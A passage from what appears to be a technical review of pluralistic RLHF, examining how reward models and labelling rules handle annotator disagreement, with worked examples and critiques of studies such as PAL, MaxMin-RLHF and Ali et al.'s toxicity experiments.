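| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | +4.2 | +10.2 |

The largest improvements were for authority and purity, two of the three foundations on which annotators agreed least. Ren and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is something a model can learn and not just noise. The results support this, since random labeling mistakes on one set of tweets would not help predict labels on another.

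But a predictable difference between annotators is not necessarily a moral difference. Ren and colleagues also replaced the learned adjustments with a count of how often each annotator used each label compared with everyone else, and the model did about as well. Much of the smaller version's improvement may therefore come from how readily people apply labels. Someone who rarely chooses "purity" may have a strict idea of purity, or may be in a hurry. These habits also vary by foundation. Two annotators who both favoured "harm" over "care" had opposite tendencies on fairness, where one mostly saw no moral content and the other readily gave the virtue label.

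The uneven assignment of tweets to annotators makes such differences harder to interpret, because the model can learn a difference between topics as if it were one between people. Ren and colleagues base their claim that some groups never labelled the same tweets on a network diagram, but they removed every link of fewer than 500 shared tweets from it. The diagram therefore shows that the groups had little overlap but can't establish that they had none.

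The lack of overlap also matters when developers use simulated annotators as a panel. Ren and colleagues had the model predict all 23 annotators' answers for each tweet, then averaged the predictions. The version with separate weights matched the merged labels considerably worse than an ordinary classifier did. They attribute this to sparse data, since the panel includes predictions for annotators who never saw a similar tweet. A jury of simulated annotators has the same weakness whenever it judges text on a topic its members did not label.

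### Inferring a type from a few answers

A chatbot's users are not among its annotators, so a model with one output per annotator has no output for them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead infer what kind of person a user is from a few choices. One network, the encoder, reads several pairs of responses along with the user's choice in each. It returns a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, that represents the user's type. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

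P(A over B, for this user) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

The encoder and the reward model are trained together, and the encoder learns to put into z whatever helps the reward model predict the same person's other choices. Nobody specifies what the numbers in z mean. A penalty keeps the distribution over z close to a standard one unless the person's choices are evidence for a different one, so the estimate of z stays uncertain for a user who has revealed little.

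Poddar and colleagues suggest that a new user could answer two to eight survey questions. The system can also pick the questions whose answers would be most informative about z. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed for the same performance. For a language model, a question that everybody answers the same way would give no information about z.

They tested the method on preferences built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always preferred the more helpful response, and the other always preferred the more honest one. An ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 correctly predicted 49.8% of their choices, while the new method predicted 74.8%. With four simulated users, the new method raised accuracy from 53.5% to 61.5%.

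The ordinary model scored about 50% because of how the test was designed. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. If two equally common types of user make opposite choices on every remaining pair, a model that can't tell them apart will be right half the time. The test shows that the encoder can distinguish the types, but it doesn't measure how much real users would gain. If people agreed on 80% of pairs, raising accuracy from 50% to 75% on the other 20% would add only 5 percentage points overall.

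Real people are also less consistent than these simulated users. Suppose there are two equally common types, and a person's answers fit their own type 80% of the time. A system that goes by the majority of seven answers would identify the type correctly 97% of the time. If answers fit the type only 60% of the time, the system would be right 71% of the time, and the remaining 29% of users would get responses meant for the other type.

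### Blending prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each person as a blend of a few prototypes. It uses the ideal point model from psychology, in which a person has a favourite position in some space and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

Answers to the expenses question can be placed on a single scale, from 0 for protecting the friend no matter what to 10 for reporting him at once. Suppose one prototype is at 1 and another at 9. Someone who is 75% the first prototype and 25% the second has an ideal point of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. If the private talk is at 2 and telling the manager is at 8, their squared distances from that point are 1 and 25, so this person prefers the talk. With the weights reversed, the ideal point is 7 and the person prefers telling the manager. PAL learns the prototypes, the positions of the responses and each person's weights from choices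 alone, in a space with more dimensions.

For a new user, developers keep the prototypes fixed and estimate only the weights. Each choice the user makes narrows the range of possible weights. If the user prefers the response at 2 to the one at 8, their ideal point is below 5, and if they also prefer a response at 6 to the one at 2, it is above 4. More prototypes mean more weights to estimate, and Chen and colleagues found that new users then had to answer more questions. In simulations with too few labels per person, learning several prototypes gave less accurate predictions than assuming that everyone wanted the same thing.

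PAL works very well when researchers build the disagreement into the data. In one test, they added colour filters to images so that two groups of simulated users preferred different colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single shared preference. But on real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, adding prototypes barely changed PAL's accuracy for known users, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

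Chen and colleagues blame the dataset. Its makers gave annotators a strict rubric and kept only those whose choices matched the researchers' own often enough, which would remove most of the differences that PAL is designed to find. This is plausible, but PAL also used a small text encoder for the summaries, which may not have captured the features people disagreed about. An earlier personalised model with 6 billion parameters did a little better on the same data, with 61.7% for known users and 60.7% for new ones, so knowing the user seems to have added only about one percentage point.

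PAL and variational preference learning both require data that shows which choices came from the same person, so they cannot use data with merged labels. Xu and colleagues ask developers to release each annotator's preferences.

### Privacy and agreeable answers

Poddar and colleagues point out that their method needs only a few of a user's choices and no personal information. Users don't have to state their age, religion or politics, so the system can't stereotype them on that basis. But their choices can reveal the same things. Somebody who keeps preferring responses that treat abortion as murder tells the company a lot about their beliefs, and z stores this in a form the user can't read. A written value profile is more intrusive to collect, but the user can find and correct mistakes in it.

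An accurate model of a user creates another problem. If the model infers that someone puts friends first, it will reward advice to stand by the friend, and this user may never see the case for the colleagues harmed by that choice. Halpern et al. warn that fitting a model to each individual can create echo chambers.

Developers could reduce this risk by personalising only style. Length and format cause much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data, so users might still get most of the benefit. But these methods infer a single type from all of a person's choices, without separating a preference for short answers from a preference for loyalty.

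### Mixtures of group rewards

Developers can also train one reward model for each of several groups. If they don't know each person's group, they can infer it from that person's choices. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with several reward models. They repeatedly assign each person to the model that gives that person's choices the highest probability, then retrain each model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

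Suppose someone has made three choices. The first group's model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second group's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.34 and 0.14, so the person joins the first group. In a test with 60 simulated users from two equal groups, every user was in the right group after four rounds.

GPT-4 simulated these users by following one of two instructions about what to prefer, so there were two groups and the researchers knew how many to look for. Real people may not divide so clearly. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, annotators' traits explained only a small part of the variation, and a group formed by age or religion would contain people who disagree about most contested questions. A reward model for that group would again learn the preferences of the majority within it. Grouping people by their choices avoids this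 only if people who agree on one topic also agree on others. If people who side with a friend over expenses disagree about a classmate's essay, no small number of groups will fit everyone.

When groups differ consistently, a single reward model can predict one group's preferences very badly. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one on the choices of two simulated groups. When the groups were the same size, it correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing. They also prove a lower bound on the mismatch between the single reward and a group's own reward. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

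### The average and the worst-off group

A developer with one reward model per group may still want a single policy for everyone, which requires combining the rewards. Suppose 70% of users put friendship first and 30% put honesty first. Response A recommends a private talk, response B recommends telling the manager, and response C recommends a private talk followed by a report if the friend doesn't repay the money within a week.

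| Response | Friendship group (70%) | Honesty group (30%) | Weighted average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.5 |

Averaging the rewards selects A, which scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.10, but gives the honesty group nothing it wants. The worst-off rule compares answers only by the lower of their two rewards, and it selects C, which neither group likes best. This rule ignores group size, so it would still select C if the honesty group were 1% of users. That protects minorities, but it also lets any group that developers choose to recognise block an answer that nearly everyone else prefers.

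The worst-off rule also requires a zero point for each group's rewards, which preference labels can't supply. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 3 to all of the honesty group's rewards would fit its choices equally well. Its rewards would then be 3 for A, 6 for B and 4.5 for C. The lower of the two groups' rewards would be 3 for A and 2 for C, so the rule would choose A. Averaging would still favor A, because every response's average would rise by 0.9. Developers have to set the zero points, for instance at the reward of the starting model's responses, before they can say which group is worst off.

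Chakraborty and colleagues apply the worst-off rule during reinforcement learning. At each step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Because the algorithm averages each group's reward over all prompts, high rewards on other prompts can offset a group's low reward on the question about the expenses.

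The first MaxMin experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews and ignored length, while the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. A review can be both, so the experiment shows that the method can satisfy a preference the single reward missed, but not what happens when the two groups' preferences conflict.

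In larger experiments, GPT-4 again simulated the groups and also judged how often each policy's responses beat the starting model's. Averaged over three datasets, the MaxMin policy won 57% of comparisons by each group's standards. Policies trained on a single reward, from data with a ten-to-one majority, won 55% by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. Each test had only 50 prompts, but the single-reward policies' average win rate by the minority's standards was below 50% on all three datasets. MaxMin also beat most of the single-reward policies by the majority's standards, which suggests that these groups' preferences, too, conflicted less than those of the friendship and honesty groups.

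*MPO* (2025) criticises the method for the computation its several reward models require and for unstable training when objectives compete. Xu and colleagues suggest evaluating such methods by what they call minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model trained for it alone. In the example, the honesty group loses 3 points of reward if A is chosen and 1.5 if C is chosen. Unlike the worst-off rule, this measure doesn't change if somebody adds a constant to a group's scores.

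### Matching the split on every pair

Halpern and colleagues need neither predefined groups nor annotator identifiers. They train a small set of weighted reward functions so that the functions' weighted votes on a pair of responses match the split among annotators, which they call pairwise calibration. For example, three functions with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 match an 80/20 split if the first two prefer the majority's choice and the third prefers the other response.

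| Question | Function 1 (0.4) | Function 2 (0.4) | Function 3 (0.2) | Predicted share for the friend or relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's expenses | Friend | Employer | Friend | 60% |
| A cousin's tax return | Cousin | Cousin | Tax office | 80% |
| A classmate's essay | School | Classmate | School | 40% |

If annotators split 60–40, 80–20 and 40–60 on these questions, the set of reward functions is perfectly calibrated. No function represents a fixed group of people, so it doesn't matter that the people who side with the friend differ from those who side with the classmate. The calibration error is the average of (predicted share − actual share)² over all pairs. A single reward function can only predict 0% or 100%, so its error on the first question is at least (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

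A small set of reward functions can get close to the annotators' splits for the same reason that a small poll can. If developers could draw 25 people at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected error would be at most 0.25 / 25 = 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows at most in inverse proportion to the allowed error.

In practice nobody can observe people's reward functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues build the set one function at a time. They train the first on the annotators' vote shares. If it prefers A on a pair where A got 60% of the votes, the set overstates support for A by 40 points, and this error pushes the next function towards B. After adding each function, they recalculate how much weight every function in the set gets.

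They tested sets of up to eight functions, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose votes come from models instead of people. On all four, two to four functions were enough to get a lower error than any single function could.

Beating the best single function is easy on two of the datasets. Two exactly opposite functions with equal weights would predict a 50–50 split on every pair without having learned anything, yet they would beat it whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. The results for PersonalLLM (76%) and the Reddit summaries (84%) are more informative. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels, which can predict a 60% share directly from the gap between two scores. Such a model might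 be as well calibrated, but it would give developers one policy instead of several.

The functions in each set ranked responses differently, which Halpern and colleagues take as evidence that the functions capture distinct preferences. However, each new function learns from the errors of the earlier ones, and with about four annotators per pair, some of those errors are due to chance. A function could therefore differ from the others without reflecting a view that anyone holds.

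A calibrated set could also include an extreme function. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers without losing much calibration, but they count a function as an outlier only if it disagrees with people's choices more than twice as often as the best possible function does. This definition is lenient when people are divided. In MultiPref, the best possible function disagrees at least 37% of the time, so an outlier must disagree more than 74% of the time. A function that took the minority's side on every pair would disagree 63% of the time, so it would not count as an outlier.

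Even if the set matches how people split on every pair, it may not match their favourites among several responses. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody's favourite is B. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, the pairs split the same way, but B is the favourite of half the population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no method can distinguish such populations using only pairwise votes, and that developers would need rankings or choices from larger sets of responses.

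Each function in the set produces its own policy. Developers can show users all the policies' answers, pick a policy at random according to the weights, or let users choose one. Halpern and colleagues keep the set small partly to limit echo chambers, since a handful of policies can't be tailored to every individual. But someone who chooses the policy that always sides with friends will still mostly hear that view. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the population on highly contested questions, though they add that a seemingly neutral answer can frame the question in a biased way.

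## How much do labelling choices change the trained model?

A labelling rule can change a reward model's scores but have little effect on the final policy's outputs. To measure its effect, researchers need to process the same human feedback in several ways, train language models on each version and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, did this with ratings from 1,095 people. They mostly used DPO, so most of their results don't involve a separate reward model.

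### Ratings of gender-related responses

Ali and colleagues took prompts about gender from existing test sets, such as a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. A language model without safety filters answered the prompts, sometimes with instructions to write as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality. The researchers selected 1,761 of the 37,884 resulting prompt–response pairs for people to rate.

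Participants in the United States and Germany each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each response, which gave 27,375 ratings in total, or 5,475 for each quality.

Participants rated the same response differently in 85% of cases. "Agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings here, so the figure doesn't show how far apart the ratings were. Of the responses rated emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic.

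Ali and colleagues then estimated how ratings differed between demographic groups. The percentages they report, such as men rating responses "18% less toxic" than women did, are changes in the odds of a higher rating. If half the women agreed that a response was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men agreed. The last column of the table gives the same conversion for every significant difference.

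| Group | Compared with | Quality | Change in odds | Share agreeing if 50% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −20.9% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +27.9% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
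| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −40.6% | 37% |

The abstract gives 27.9% as the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness, but the regression results list it under sensitivity. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities, and neither politics nor ethnicity made a significant difference to toxicity ratings.

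People within each group also disagreed. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on "conservative feedback" is therefore trained on judgments that often contradict each other.

### Training on one group's feedback

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, most with their safety training removed. GPT-4o mini then rated how toxic each response was, from 0 to 1, and whether it showed emotional awareness. The researchers compared these ratings with those of the same models before fine-tuning and pooled the results across all seven models.

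The first experiment compared models trained on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant and appeared only in the quality that people had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than models trained on men's.

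The results for emotional awareness may seem reversed, since conservative and Black participants had rated the responses as more emotionally aware. One possible reason is that generous raters marked fewer responses as poor, which left less for training to correct. GPT-4o mini's ratings of emotional awareness may also be closer to those of liberal and White participants. If so, the scores partly measure how closely each group's ratings match GPT-4o mini's.

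The consistency across seven models is weaker evidence than it looks. The study's 138 Black participants each rated five randomly drawn responses, which gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The two groups' training sets therefore contained different responses as well as different opinions. If one set happened to have better examples, all seven models trained on it would benefit. To rule this out, the researchers would have to repeat the training on several random samples from each group, or have both groups rate the same responses.

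### Five ways of handling disagreement

In the third experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on all the toxicity ratings and on versions of the data produced by four other rules. These rules were to take the majority vote, keep only unanimous labels, pick one label at random, or average a response's ratings and round to the nearest point on the scale.

They do not report how many preference pairs each rule produced, but the number of labels follows from the rules and how often people disagreed.

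| Rule | Change in toxicity | Labels left |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Averaged ratings | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One random label | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus | −0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement is informative, and that majority vote and consensus suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment.

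The result for averaging is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Averaging also removes disagreement, yet it achieved about 85% of the improvement over majority vote that keeping every rating did. If one person strongly disagrees that a response is toxic, another agrees and a third strongly agrees, the averaged label is "neutral", which nobody chose. Keeping every rating used three times as many labels and scored only 0.013 higher than averaging, a difference that was not significant.

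A more likely explanation is that averaging makes better use of the scale. In the example above, majority vote has no winner because all three raters chose different points. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so the label could be "strongly disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". If three raters picked points at random, all three would differ 48% of the time. Real raters agree more often, but some responses had only two raters, and any disagreement between two raters is a tie. Majority vote on this scale must often have meant picking one rater's answer at random, which would explain why the two rules gave nearly the same result.

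This noise matters more because of how DPO uses the data. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, Ali and colleagues accepted the one that participants had rated better on the quality in question. But each participant saw only five of the 1,761 responses. Even if the pool had contained five responses to every prompt, only about 2% of participants would have rated two responses to the same prompt, so most pairs must combine ratings from different people. If a strict rater calls one response toxic and a lenient rater calls an equally rude one non-toxic, the pair records a preference that neither rater expressed. Averaging several people's ratings and training on many pairs both reduce this problem.

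The small amount of data could explain much of the poor result for full consensus. About 15% of responses had unanimous ratings, and DPO can use such a response only if another response to the same prompt also has a unanimous rating, and a different one. If unanimity were independent across responses, only about 2% of the possible pairs would remain. A model trained on so few pairs will barely change, however good the labels are.

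Ali and colleagues matched the amount of data when comparing groups of people and when comparing training algorithms, but they report no such control for the five rules. A simple control would be to train on 260 randomly chosen responses with averaged ratings. If this also reduced toxicity by only about 0.04, the problem with consensus would be its small dataset. A much larger reduction would mean that removing contested responses is itself harmful.

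None of the rules clearly reduced the models' general knowledge. Accuracy on 1,000 test questions, averaged over the seven models, changed by about 1 percentage point or less under every rule.

### Five points, three points or two

In the second experiment, Ali and colleagues compared rating scales. They merged the points of the original scale into a three-point version (disagree, neutral, agree) and a binary version without the neutral ratings.

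| Scale | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Two points | −0.198 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the binary one, and Ali and colleagues conclude that binary feedback wastes information. This is probably right, but the amount of data changed here too. Suppose people disagree that one response is toxic and strongly disagree that another is. The five-point scale records a preference for the second response, while the shorter scales record a tie. The binary version also lost every neutral rating. The five-point scale may therefore have helped by producing more pairs.

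The difference between five and three points is only 0.017. The paper reports almost the same p-value for this difference (0.0140) as for the much larger one between five and two points (0.0141). It calls only the smaller difference marginal, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

Participants never used the shorter scales, and someone who chose "neutral" might have picked a side if given only two options. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would collect ratings on each scale separately. Still, the result is a good reason for developers who already have five-point ratings not to reduce them to yes or no before training.

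### DPO and GRPO

The fourth experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and each one receives a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / SD of the group's rewards

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.625 and the SD is 0.30, so the advantages are 1.24, 0.58, −0.41 and −1.40. Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely.

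Ali and colleagues turned the ratings into rewards with a fixed table. For toxicity, "strongly disagree" became 1.0, "disagree" 0.8, "neutral" 0.5, "agree" 0.2 and "strongly agree" 0. They ran GRPO on the toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, and DPO on the combined ratings and on each set separately.

| Method and ratings | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
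| DPO, toxicity | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional awareness | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

Training on the combined ratings with DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as training with GRPO, and improved emotional awareness about three times as much. But the GRPO models may hardly have changed. Each of the seven scored within 0.2 percentage points of its untrained version on the 1,000 general knowledge questions, a difference of at most two answers. DPO on the same ratings changed one model's score by 2.2 points and two others' by at least 1 point.

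The source of the GRPO rewards is also unclear. Participants rated only the original 1,761 responses, and the paper doesn't describe a reward model that could score the new responses generated during training. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that DPO would beat reinforcement learning with a well-trained reward model.

With DPO, training on emotional awareness ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.146, which is 60% of the reduction from toxicity ratings and close to the reduction from majority vote. Training on toxicity ratings improved emotional awareness almost as much as training on emotional awareness ratings did, and the difference was not significant. Much of the change therefore didn't depend on which of the two qualities people had rated.

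This could be because both sets of ratings favoured the same responses. An answer written by an "empathetic person" will usually seem both kinder and less toxic than one written by a "believer in patriarchy", so a policy can learn to imitate such answers from either set. Some of the change could also come from fine-tuning itself. Ali and colleagues compared their models only with untrained ones. Training another model on randomly shuffled ratings would show how much of the improvement depended on people's judgements.

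### Is a less toxic model more pluralistic?

Ali and colleagues argue that their results remove an apparent conflict between safety and inclusion, because the more inclusive ways of handling ratings also produced safer models. They treat inclusion as a property of the training data, however, and the toxicity score doesn't measure whether the trained models served a wider range of people.

GPT-4o mini applied one definition of toxicity to every response. A model that always politely advised the user to report his friend's padded expenses would have a toxicity score close to 0, but it would never give the advice that a large minority prefers. The score could even improve as a model became less pluralistic, if it stopped expressing views that GPT-4o mini rates as disrespectful but some participants do not.

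The researchers had two experts check 50 of the automated scores and found 85% agreement on average across toxicity and emotional awareness. This supports using GPT-4o mini to compare models on these definitions, but two experts can't represent the groups in the study. A more direct test would have been to have men and women, or liberals and conservatives, rate the trained models' responses, and then check whether the least satisfied group had become more satisfied.

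*VALUEFLOW* lists three kinds of test that suit pluralism better: leaderboards that score several objectives separately, tests of whether a model can be steered between competing objectives, and evaluations in which a jury judges the outcome. Researchers would also have to sample several responses to each prompt to test whether a model matches a population's spread of views. Ali and colleagues set their models to give the same response each time a prompt was repeated, so they could not have measured a wider range of answers.

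They also pooled the results of seven language models, which is useful for comparing labelling rules but hides how much the outcome depended on the starting model.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts from a language model, called its base model, which has already learned associations with words such as "loyalty" and "freedom" from an enormous amount of text.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama favoured variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, the choice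 of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested this pattern with lists of words that psychologists had sorted by value. The lists included agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. They used 54 prompts and ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

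When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between the groups divided by their typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. Both groups still favoured communion words among their highest-scoring tokens. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

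The researchers repeated the test with a dictionary of moral foundations. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and purity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed, and the differences for authority, loyalty and purity kept the same direction. These last three results are weak evidence of a preference, because a model that ranks "obedience" highly as both the best and the worst thing in the world may simply give the word a high probability as an answer to a question about morals.

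### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Three of the four Gemma reward models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama ones had more than 8 billion, so comparing existing models can't fully separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the probabilities that the language models themselves gave to agency and communion words. Gemma and Llama showed the same difference there, both before and after instruction training.

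They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using the relation between rewards and probabilities on which DPO is based. The plain log ratio has a practical problem. It can be huge for a meaningless token that both models would almost never write. They corrected for this by weighting the ratio by the token's average probability:

weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

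Here p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60%, the score is the mean probability (0.35) times the log ratio (1.79), or 0.63. For a token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9 but the weighted score is only about 0.000003.

To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". All ten words ranked highest in a comparison with the original model. The researchers then compared seven Llama models with three Gemma models on the question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap generally grew with model size. Size therefore can't explain the difference between the two families.

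### Can preference data remove the difference?

In the most informative experiment, new reward models were trained from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley–Terry loss, so only the base model differed.

With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing before it closed. Over the whole run, the Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model's scores rose for communion words such as "families".

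The researchers then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection. More pairs reduced the gap between Gemma and Llama, and the source of the pairs made little difference. They estimate that mitigating the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more.

That number applies to two small models and one pair of values, and two further results show how much it can vary. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one did. The gap between it and the other models didn't narrow during training on Skywork, and remained after training on the largest set of pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which might also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues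 say separating the two effects would take more targeted experiments.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are much smaller, with about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs. Even if a developer chose carefully between soft labels and majority votes on either dataset, how the reward model scores freedom and friendship could still depend largely on its base model. Community Alignment is more promising for changing those scores because it has almost 200,000 comparisons.

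The number of pairs is only a rough guide to how much they will change a reward model's ranking of values such as freedom and love, because most pairs in a general dataset probably contain little information about those values. For example, a label for the clearer of two explanations of a database doesn't show how to rank freedom and love. A few thousand pairs in which freedom and love conflict might change the ranking more than 100,000 ordinary pairs. Christian and colleagues propose research on reweighting and augmenting the data, but did not test either method.

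Two reward models can agree with each other and still disagree with the annotators, so closing the gap between them would not prove that the labels determine how the models rank the words. To measure that disagreement, researchers would need to know how the annotators rank the same words.

### From single words to full responses

Scoring single words lets researchers check every possible answer instead of relying on a sample, but people rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing in the world in one word. The 54 prompts are also rewordings of two questions, so they show that the result doesn't depend on phrasing, but not that it holds for other subjects.

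The method may overstate the base model's influence on normal responses. Preference datasets consist mainly of longer answers to ordinary requests, so the labels provide little guidance on one-word answers to abstract questions, and the reward model has to rely on what it learned earlier. The labels might matter more for a question like the one about the friend's expenses, which is closer to what annotators judged.

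There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond one word. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and found similar preferences. Ghate and colleagues tested full responses and found that different models leaned towards the same secular values, though they did not trace this to the base models. To establish the practical effect, someone would have to train policies with reward models that differed only in their base model, then compare the policies' advice. Christian and colleagues infer that policies would inherit the difference, but they did not train any.

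No other team appears to have repeated Ali's or Christian's experiments. The closest support for Christian's findings comes from Murthy and colleagues (2026), who tracked value trade-offs in language models through RLHF. According to Christian and colleagues, that study also found that gaps between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not close.

Other recent work examines influences on reward models besides labelling. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to answer order. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin et al. (2026) found that seemingly minor design choices can substantially affect how reward models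 generalise. Researchers who compare labelling rules therefore need to keep the base model and training method fixed, then repeat the comparison with other models and methods.

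## Whose judgements should the labels represent?

A developer who keeps every annotator's label still has to decide why those people's judgements should count. Suppose ten annotators read the reply that tells the user to talk to his friend in private and not to go to the manager yet. Six think it is harmless, and four call it harmful because the company will keep losing money. The developer could treat the four as mistaken, as a sign that 40% of the public would object, or as a minority that was outvoted.

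### Three roles for annotators

Coyne describes three roles annotators can play. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers can overrule an annotator they disagree with.

In the second role, annotators provide evidence by telling the designers something they didn't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. The labels then give the designers a reason to change their minds.

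In the third role, authority, annotators have some right to decide because of who they are, whether or not they know more than the designers. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He thinks taking an annotation job isn't enough to gain this right. The annotators also have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by their decisions.

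The table applies these roles to the label "harmful", with evidence split into its two kinds.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | Is low agreement a fault? | How to merge the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Is this harmful under our policy?" | Yes | Majority vote, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the likely consequences | "Given what you know, would this advice cause harm?" | Usually | Majority vote, perhaps with more weight for experts |
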